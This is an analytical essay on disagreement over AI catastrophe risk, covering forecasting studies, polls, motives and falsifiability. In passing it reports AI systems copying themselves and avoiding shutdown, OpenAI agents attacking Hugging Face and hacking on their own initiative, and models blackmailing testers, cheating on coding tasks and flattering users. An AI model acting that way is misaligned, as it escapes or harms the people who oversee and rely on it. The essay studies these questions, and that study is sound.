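A good crux must be important and uncertain. If AIs killed growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. But skeptics gave this only about one chance in 400, so they expect to learn little from waiting to find out. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each change in forecast by its probability. In one of their examples, a forecaster at 20% sees a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would move to 28% if it can and to 15.7% if it can't. For the concerned group, this question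 would be among the more valuable ones.

A question can inform people without bringing them closer to agreement, so the organisers also calculated how far apart each answer would leave every pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant. By this measure, the best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world.

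For this question, the typical pair were participants with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

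The organisers took the geometric mean of their odds, which gave "yes" a chance of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The project's official measure uses logarithms and gives a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35% of the gap.

An alarming discovery would push Blake and Yael further apart in percentage points. They are expected to converge because the answer will probably be "no", which would reassure Yael. Like Nora, Yael can't expect to move on average, because 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 comes to 22.9, which is where she started. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation uses a lower probability of "yes" than hers.

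One question could close most of the gap only if opponents disagreed about whether something will happen soon but agreed about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to almost nothing if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030, they would agree almost perfectly.

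The participants disagreed sharply about whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070; the two groups' median probabilities were 43% and 2%. They also disagreed, though not along group lines, about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely because it would show that people could control powerful AI, and four thought it would make no difference.

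Someone who starts with a low probability also can't expect a large increase to be likely. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Most of what would persuade either side may not happen until after 2030.

Each group cared most about whether people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Skeptics would learn more if other superforecasters became worried. In Elga's terms, the groups had stopped treating each other as peers on this subject, which can keep people disagreeing in the models of rational polarisation.

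These answers are not very reliable. The concerned group's median forecast if AIs were killing growing numbers of people was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The same group mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but several members then lowered their forecasts because of new interest in AI policy, so people may be poor judges of what will change their minds.

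Most of the questions will be settled in 2030, though some can come true earlier. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is relevant to the METR question but doesn't settle it, because an evaluator must conclude that models have all three abilities. Another question is whether a developer will try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power. Hacking on the system's own initiative counts as power-seeking. OpenAI briefly paused training its newest model, but that isn't clearly an attempt to disable a system.

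### The next thousand years

The groups agreed much more when they looked further ahead. Both expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years. Severe harm includes extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in people's satisfaction with their lives.

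| When severe harm from AI first happens | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so they need not add up to 100%.)

Much of the dispute is about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Skeptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. Both groups expect the change eventually, but a skeptic who expects trouble in the 2300s has little reason to support emergency measures now. Forecasts for 3023 are also even harder to trust than forecasts for 2100.

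The groups also disagreed about how to reason, which supports the fourth explanation. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was that people would go on thriving alongside something much smarter, since the arrival of humans was so bad for other large mammals.

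One concerned participant said the two groups differ in which outcome they treat as the default. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for everyone to die. If there are four, and each has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The concerned group list the things that must go right for people to survive. If there are three, and each has a 93% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to the two groups' real forecasts, and each step looks reasonable. Since both calculations describe the same event, at least one list must be wrong or incomplete. The two groups could learn more by comparing their lists than their totals.

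Skeptics were also warier of theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defended the concerned group, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory, while skeptics can just point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another reader accepted this explanation but replied that it doesn't make the theories more reliable, because long, complicated arguments about the future usually turn out wrong.

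### An evening at Harvard

An hour of discussion in March 2026 seems to have changed more minds than eight weeks of work did in 2023. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

In Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody does much to impede the companies developing it. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

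That overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Sixty-one per cent of people gave the same answer both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

Newcomers' views changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried. This fits with the adversarial collaboration, where everyone had already heard the main arguments or read them at length.

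The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%, and those who became more worried tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It could equally be the effect of hearing a good speaker on an unfamiliar subject. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker helped to write the study, which had no comparison group. If Narayanan had given the talk instead, newcomers might have left less worried and just as confident.

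The event offers a clue about the link that Field found. Hearing the argument for danger probably makes some newcomers more worried, but before the talk, audience members who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than those who knew less.

### Two opposed teams look for a disagreement

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams tried to find predictions for the next few years that they strongly disagreed about. They were surprised to find none. That November the two teams published a joint essay listing 11 points of agreement.

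Both teams thought AI might match the best experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within ten years. They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team thought this only slightly more likely than not. The three members of that team who took part gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

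The teams also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted independent audits, more technical expertise in government and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They thought it was generally good for AI to spread through the economy. They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though only one team expected an intelligence explosion.

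The two teams could not agree about what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, because high benchmark scores don't mean that AI can do the work. The *AI 2027* team accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real work but think it is smaller. They also think solving alignment will be essential for strong AGI, because other ways of controlling AI will fail once it is much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment useful but place more weight on those other methods.

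This matches what happened to the second explanation in the adversarial collaboration. In both cases the long-term dispute was large, and researchers could not trace most of it to disagreements about the next few years. In response, both teams started work on measurements that could show earlier which future is coming.

### Whether the split is about values

The camps in these studies all seem to want to avoid extinction, and a low forecast doesn't imply a lack of concern. Several skeptics in the adversarial collaboration found their own low forecasts worrying. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying was already "too damn high" and called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

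But the studies were mostly about what will happen, and values matter more when people decide what to do. Two people who both put the risk at 2% could still disagree about whether to accept it for the sake of faster cures. The podcast study would probably miss this disagreement, because its method counts only claims that contradict each other, not differences of emphasis.

It can also miss disputes about which problem deserves attention. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued on the podcast that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The economist Paul Krugman argued that today's automation is not a new kind of threat. The models classified their conclusions as incompatible but found no conflicting premises, since Krugman was discussing how fast jobs are disappearing and Ng was discussing priorities. Gebru's objection to Yudkowsky is largely about priorities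 too. Neither the adversarial collaboration nor the joint essay was designed to represent her camp, so they provide little evidence about whether values divide it from the others.

Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that moral values are not the main source of conflict. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because none of the collaboration's four explanations was specifically about moral values. The fourth came closest, but it was mostly about which kinds of argument to trust. Preferring track records to theories is neither a forecast nor a moral value, and Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types of premise don't separate out disputes about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

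They also suggest that research and new evidence can narrow disagreements over forecasts and causes, while disagreements over values may need negotiation. For AI, disputes over forecasts may be harder to settle than disputes over values, because the best available question was expected to remove only a twentieth of the gap by 2030, and people can negotiate much sooner than that. The joint essay records agreement on audits and protection for whistleblowers, though it doesn't settle when, or whether, strong AGI will arrive.

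## How far identity, interests and experience explain the split

The people in those studies gave reasons for their views, but their opponents often attribute those views to the party they support, who pays them or how little they have used AI. These explanations are easiest to check among the general public, because pollsters ask thousands of people about their party, age and use of chatbots as well as their opinions.

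### Is the public polarised?

Americans have become more worried about AI, but they have mostly moved in the same direction. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports shares of 52% and 9% from a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. If we score "more concerned" as −1, "equally both" as 0 and "more excited" as 1, the average distance from the mean was about 0.60 in both years. So opinions shifted without spreading out, though a question with three answers can't show whether people who were already concerned became more so.

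*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that used random samples. In every one, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. How divided they look depends on the answers a survey offers. Pew offers a middle answer, and 37% choose it. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports that when Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, 57% said bad and 42% said good. Most people in the Ipsos survey avoided the extremes, with only 17% calling AI extremely bad and 2% extremely good.

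Wording affects answers even more when polls ask about extinction. The figures below come from Ipsos, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Politico poll described in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and a survey of registered voters by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Answer | Pollster and month (2026) | Share |
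|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September | 63% |
| High risk of human extinction | Ipsos, October | 33% |
| Human extinction from AI is likely | Jain, May–June | 27% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, September | 17% |

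These answers are compatible, because a person can be very concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely. Few voters prioritise AI, with only 6% of Jain's respondents naming it as one of their two most important issues.

Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they worry about AI, but the gap is fairly small and recently reversed. These are the shares who said they were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

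| Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 45 |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 |
| 2026 | 56 | 49 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is now half as wide as in 2021. In a group with equal numbers of each, guessing that everyone is more concerned than excited about AI would be right 52.5% of the time. Guessing that all the Democrats are and none of the Republicans are would be right 53.5% of the time.

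The parties differ more on other questions. In the Ipsos poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40% of Democrats but 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But most people in both parties said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and most in both opposed a new data centre in their community.

Profession divides people more than party does. When Pew surveyed AI experts in 2024, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Pew found its experts through AI conferences, so they had already chosen to work on the technology.

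Hostility is harder to judge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which used a non-random online sample, reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone also shot at the home of an Indianapolis legislator and left a note saying "no more data centers", and police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. But anger at a technology or its makers is different from dislike of fellow citizens who disagree about it, the kind of hostility that the warmth scale measures in American politics.

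### Party and group identity

If people take their opinions on AI from their party, those opinions should change when the party's leaders take a position. In the early years, leaders had taken few positions for supporters to follow. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American state legislators, found broad support for AI policy in both parties and attributed this partly to the absence of established party cues, the signals supporters use to learn where their party stands.

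President Trump has since embraced AI, and Axios (2026) suggests that this may be reassuring members of his party. Pew's figures fit that explanation. Since 2023, concern has fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans and risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats, but it has hardly changed among moderates in either party. We would expect people with the strongest political commitments to respond most to political cues.

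The pace of AI may be another example. In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, several AI executives called for a slowdown and Trump rejected the idea. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) then reported an AP-NORC poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap between the parties had apparently grown from 5 points to about 25. The pollsters used different wording and methods, so Trump's statement may account for only part of the change.

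Axios also offers an explanation that doesn't involve cues, which is that young voters lean left and many of them fear AI will take entry-level jobs. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75% in two years. This could explain why Democrats became more worried, but not why conservative Republicans became less worried.

Surveys alone can't show whether voters follow leaders or the reverse. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, reports that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats are keener than others on moderating what AI systems produce, which matches what those parties' politicians say.

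An experiment can separate the two by randomly assigning what people hear. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans that one party or the other backed an invented trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people heard that their own party opposed it or the other party favoured it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a misconception about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against a person's party made it 28% less persuasive. These results show that party loyalty affects whom people listen to, including chatbots, but neither experiment covered forecasts about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered to run until November 2026, asks people to think about a particular part of their identity and then measures their views on AI policy.

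Research on "cultural cognition", led by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, suggests why group identity might sway informed people too. An individual's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can alienate their friends. People therefore tend to accept claims about risk that suit their group. Kahan's team found that Americans who knew more science were more divided over climate change than those who knew less.

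Something similar could happen in the AI camps, where the group is a professional circle and people who disagree can lose colleagues as well as friends. Party loyalty explains little about these camps, since Bannon and Sanders can demand restrictions from the same stage. Party loyalty seems to affect how the public feels about AI policy more than what specialists expect from the technology.

### Money and careers

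*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. Texas Public Radio reports that they and Ben Horowitz founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). The PAC also campaigns against politicians who want to regulate AI.

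People who warn of catastrophe have financial ties as well. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds research on AI safety. Its founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company and is Dario Amodei's sister.

Interests explain some of the politics well. An investor in AI companies has an obvious reason to oppose rules that would delay their products. Interests explain forecasts less well. Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both profit when people buy more AI, yet Amodei asks for a slower pace and Huang argues against it. Brockman and Altman run the same company, but Brockman funds opponents of regulation while Altman has supported a slowdown. Someone who wants to sell AI could call it harmless, inevitable or even dangerously powerful, so we can't predict which claim they will make from their interests alone.

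Beliefs also influence which careers people choose. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to join an AI company, and someone who expects it to kill everyone has more reason to apply for a safety grant. Employees' views would therefore match their employers' interests in a survey even if nobody had changed their mind after being hired. Jacob Coxon's case is useful because he kept his fears when he gave up the job, though one resignation can't show how common that is.

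### Different experience of the tools

*The three realities of AI*, an Axios article, divides people into power users, who run AI agents around the clock, doubters, who still think of AI as a chatbot that makes silly mistakes, and resisters. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents, complains that many people formed their opinion in a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Resisters are harder to explain by lack of experience, because Axios describes them as people who understand AI and want no part of it.

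The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) allows a comparison between AI use and party affiliation. In February and March 2026, the centre asked 1,330 Americans what effect they expected AI to have.

| Group | Positive (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 23 | 34 |
| Light users | 15 | 47 |
| Non-users | 11 | 46 |
| Republicans | 21 | 38 |
| Democrats | 13 | 45 |

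How much someone uses AI is a better guide to their attitude than their party is. Positive answers minus negative ones come to −11 for heavy users and −35 for non-users, a difference of 24 points, compared with 15 between the parties. But light users are about as negative as people who have never tried AI, and even heavy users are more negative than positive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* also reports more optimism among the people who use AI most.

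Some comparisons suggest that using AI more does not make people worry less about it. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Those under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of people under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. The share of the whole population using chatbots rose from a third to about half in under two years, and concern did not fall.

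The same thing happens between countries. Rich countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful of it, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In about half of 37 countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect it to destroy jobs (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

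These findings are consistent if people who already like AI choose to use it more. Heavy users would then be more enthusiastic than other people in every age group and country, even if using AI made no one more enthusiastic. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of a group free access to the best agents for several months, then comparing the two halves' opinions.

Using AI often may also make people more confident that they understand it without teaching them much about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the average adult 48%. Similar shares were worried, at 48% of daily users and half of all adults.

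Experience is an even weaker explanation for the split among specialists. It can correct someone who thinks AI can't write working software. But watching an agent finish a week's work in an hour doesn't show how fast hospitals will adopt such agents, or whether people could control a much more capable system.

### What gets attention

Extreme opinions can dominate a debate even when few people hold them. Suppose 100 people discuss AI online. Ten are sure of paradise, ten are sure of doom and 80 are somewhere in between. If each person at the extremes gets ten times as many views as each of the others, those 20 people will account for 200 of every 280 views, or 71%. A reader would think the group was deeply divided, even though nobody had changed their mind. These numbers are invented, but Roser began comparing surveys for a similar reason, because people who argue about AI online are not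 representative.

News organisations and social media companies earn money from attention, so they have an incentive to favour such posts, and experts have an incentive to write them. A post saying that AI will probably have mixed effects over several decades would not have spread as Coxon's warning did.

However, heavy news coverage of AI doesn't seem to have changed average opinion much. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after weeks of news about AI agents hacking companies and researchers fearing for humanity, the figure was 53%. A question about daily life may miss a growing fear of extinction, but if frightening headlines strongly influenced people's views of AI, at least some of that fear should show up here. Coverage may do more to make the camps seem large and far apart than to determine what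 most people think.

### Véliz on prediction and power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a more general argument about interests in her 2026 book *Prophecy*, which compares technology executives with oracles and astrologers. She explained the comparison on an Oxford podcast (Véliz and Green, 2026). She thinks that public predictions are more often than not "power plays in disguise", even when they sound like descriptions of the world. An executive who predicts that "tomorrow, everyone will use AI for everything" wants people to fear missing out and buy AI, which would make the prediction come true.

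Her clearest example is hiring software. Suppose a program predicts that an applicant would be a bad employee, so a company rejects him. Other companies use similar programs trained on similar data, and they reject him too. The makers can then point to his unemployment as proof that the program was accurate, even though the program helped cause it.

Véliz makes the same complaint about warnings of extinction. She thinks people use existential threat as a decisive argument for dangerous policies, and mentions philosophers who have argued that it could justify total surveillance. She wants experts to admit they don't know the future, and everyone else to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance". She also thinks companies and governments should put preparation ahead of prediction.

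She is right that a forecast can influence what happens, and that calling an outcome inevitable discourages people from trying to prevent it. But a forecast that comes true because people believed it is still correct. Someone deciding whether to retrain needs to know whether employers will adopt AI, even if those employers do so because executives told them everyone else would.

Many predictions about AI also can't fulfil themselves in this way. Believing that a superintelligence will be controllable does not make it so. Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster in the hope that governments will believe them and prevent it. Such a warning is an attempt to exercise power, but it can still be correct.

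Véliz relies on predictions too. On the podcast she said that we are "very far away" from AI much smarter than people. That is a forecast on a subject where she asks experts to admit ignorance, and it supports the policies she prefers. Preparation also requires forecasts, since nobody can prepare for everything. She accepts some, including weather forecasts and public health predictions about whole populations.

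The New World's *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly* agrees with her that technology executives' forecasts push people towards a future that would make those executives richer. It advises graduates who hear such forecasts in speeches to boo. But it concedes that the executives probably know more than the rest of us about what is coming in technology, and that they may be right.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

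Debunking a belief, in this sense, means explaining it by something other than its truth, such as the believer's salary. Even if that explanation is correct, the belief may still be true. A locksmith who wants to sell you a new lock may be right that your current one is easy to pick, and you learn more about the lock by trying to pick it than by examining his finances.

Bayes' rule shows how a speaker's motive can affect the weight her statement deserves. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and an expert tells you that it is. If she would say this 80% of the time when a model is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe, her statement should multiply your odds by four, from 1 to 4 to even, which raises your estimate to 50%.

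Now suppose you hear the same claim from someone who sells protection against dangerous models, and who would make it 90% of the time whether or not it was true. His statement isn't evidence either way, so you should stay at 20%. People often drop to 5%, treating the statement as evidence against the claim because he has an interest in it. That would be justified only if he were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

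People deserve more trust than usual when they speak against their interests. The model's sales director might admit to a danger 30% of the time when it was real and 2% of the time when it wasn't. Her admission would then multiply the odds that the danger was real by 15, raising a 20% probability to 79%.

It can be hard to tell whether a statement serves the speaker's interests. Amodei's call for a slower pace might cost Anthropic sales, which would mean he was speaking against his own interests. Critics can reply that warning about a product's power advertises it, and that strict rules would hurt smaller competitors more. Anyone who can't decide between these accounts should treat his call as weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's warning, and then look at his reasons.

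Opponents can find a motive in every camp. Accelerationist investors own shares, and safety researchers often depend on donors who take catastrophe seriously. Campaigners against present harms compete with safety researchers for regulators' attention, and professors who expect AI to be a normal technology can win readers who are tired of hype. Véliz was selling a book. But a motive isn't enough to refute a claim. Superintelligence will either arrive by 2035 or not, so people on one side of that question are right, even though both sides have motives.

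A motive should still lower trust when listeners have to take the speaker's word. If an AI company publishes four tests its model passed and omits a fifth it failed, every published result can be accurate. Readers can't detect the omission by checking those results, which is a good reason to want outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Listeners also have to take the speaker's word for a bare estimate of p(doom), since it rests on judgement that nobody else can inspect. When a person gives an argument in full, as Modis did against Kurzweil's exponential, listeners can check it and need to know much less about the person.

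Agreement among many people is weaker evidence when they share an interest or a source. The opinions of a hundred employees who own shares in the same company are not a hundred independent judgments of its safety. The same is true of a hundred safety researchers funded by one donor.

People find it easier to discount their opponents' views as products of identity or interests than to discount their own. Someone whose friends, job and reading all come from one camp might well share its forecasts even if they were false, so they have as much reason to check those forecasts as to investigate who pays the other side.

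## Which claims can be tested, and how past forecasts have done

A forecaster's friends and salary matter less when other people can check the forecast. Some claims about AI come with a date and a clear test, while others concern events, such as human extinction, that nobody would survive to check. Most of the camps make both kinds of claim, and someone with a good record on the testable ones can be trusted more on the untestable ones than that record justifies.

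### Claims that rule something out

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. "All swans are white" passes this test because one black swan would refute it, whereas "There is a black swan somewhere" fails because no number of white swans can rule out a black one elsewhere. Australia has black swans, so the first claim is false and the second is true, but Popper wanted to separate science from other claims, not truth from falsehood.

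"Some AI will one day kill everyone" has the same form as the claim about the black swan, so no number of years without such an event can refute it. Adding a deadline would make it falsifiable. "No AI will ever kill everyone" is already falsifiable, but nobody would survive to observe the refutation. Popper's criterion is therefore little help in choosing between the two. It is more useful to ask what else each side expects, and how soon anyone could check those predictions.

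| Kind of claim | Example | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated capability | OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Test the system when the date comes |
| Economic effect | AI will take decades to transform the economy | Follow adoption and productivity for many years |
| Conditional | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die | Wait for someone to meet the condition, or study weaker systems |
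| Catastrophe this century | There is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Wait, and be alive in 2100 |

Even a capability claim with a deadline needs an impartial judge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI both set the goal and judged when it had met it. The company did publish supporting data, in which its research agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, though they rarely do high-level planning.

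Economic claims can be judged more impartially, because the government statisticians who measure the economy have no stake in the dispute. But statistics on output don't show how much of a change AI caused, and a forecast that a change will take decades can be proved wrong before then only if the change comes early.

Conditional claims are easy to overlook. The AI Futures Project's forecasters used to disagree about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they settled this by forecasting what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. That makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If governments slow AI down and the automated coder arrives in 2032, the forecasts will have been neither right nor wrong.

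Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional too. An article in Lawfare argues that it depends on three questions they haven't settled and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Researchers can study the difficulty of alignment with today's models, and we will gradually learn the answer to the third question, but nobody can safely test whether an AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

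### Scoring a set of probabilities

A single probability can't be refuted unless it is 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, she can say that unlikely events sometimes happen. But if she gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each, and her probabilities are right, six or more will happen only about once in 7,000 such sets. If six did happen, that wouldn't refute her forecasts in Popper's strict sense, but most people would stop trusting them.

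In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score such sets of forecasts. Each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average squared difference between these values and the forecasts. Lower scores are better. For the forecaster who said 10%, the six events that happened each contribute 0.9², or 0.81, and the other four each contribute 0.1², or 0.01. The total is 4.9, which divided by ten gives her a Brier score of 0.49.

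| Forecast for each of ten events | Score if six happen | Score if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Someone who knew nothing and gave every event a 50% chance would have scored much better than her when six events happened, and much worse when only one happened.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, she expects a score of 0.09. If she says 0% or 20%, she expects a worse score of 0.10. If the score used the plain difference instead of its square, she would do best to say 0% for every event she thought unlikely.

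Forecasts of extinction can't be usefully compared this way. Suppose one person gives an existential catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100 and another gives it 0.12%. If people are still thriving in 2100, the first scores 0.04 and the second does better, at almost exactly 0. If the catastrophe happens, the first does better, but nobody may be left to calculate the scores. So the lower forecast will score better in any comparison people survive to make, whether the true risk was 0.1% or 50%. Survival would be weak evidence about which person reasoned better, because it is only 1.25 times as likely on the second forecast as on the first.

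### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could count against. Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion is much less likely than Kokotajlo does. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* asks for a theory of how training produces goals, and wants that theory to make predictions about present systems as well as future ones. It doesn't ask to see a hostile superintelligence. Without such predictions, the paper argues, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

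Barnett and colleagues think the available evidence is against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its makers never trained it for, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its goals, because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that any good behaviour could be dismissed this way. A co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

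Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases of AI models behaving badly, including blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks, flattering users into delusions and, in the case of Elon Musk's Grok, praising Hitler. They say one would expect such cases if training gives models alien drives. Barnett and colleagues think the drives look human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was himself human. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commentator signing as S.K. replies that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it online, a drive very few people have. But neither side had said in advance which behaviour would count as alien, so each could fit the cases to its theory afterwards.

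S.K. has a better reply to the argument from everyday good behaviour. No existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking now. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and Barnett and colleagues' more hopeful one therefore both predict that today's models will mostly behave well. If that is right, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives little reason to favour either theory.

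Whether a claim is testable can depend on the rival view it is compared with. For years Yudkowsky expected AI to become extremely powerful, while many experts thought this was impossible or centuries away. Events so far fit his view better than theirs, but they don't support him over Erdil, who also expects powerful AI but thinks people will keep it safe. Forecasters can wrongly treat evidence against one opponent's view as evidence against another's.

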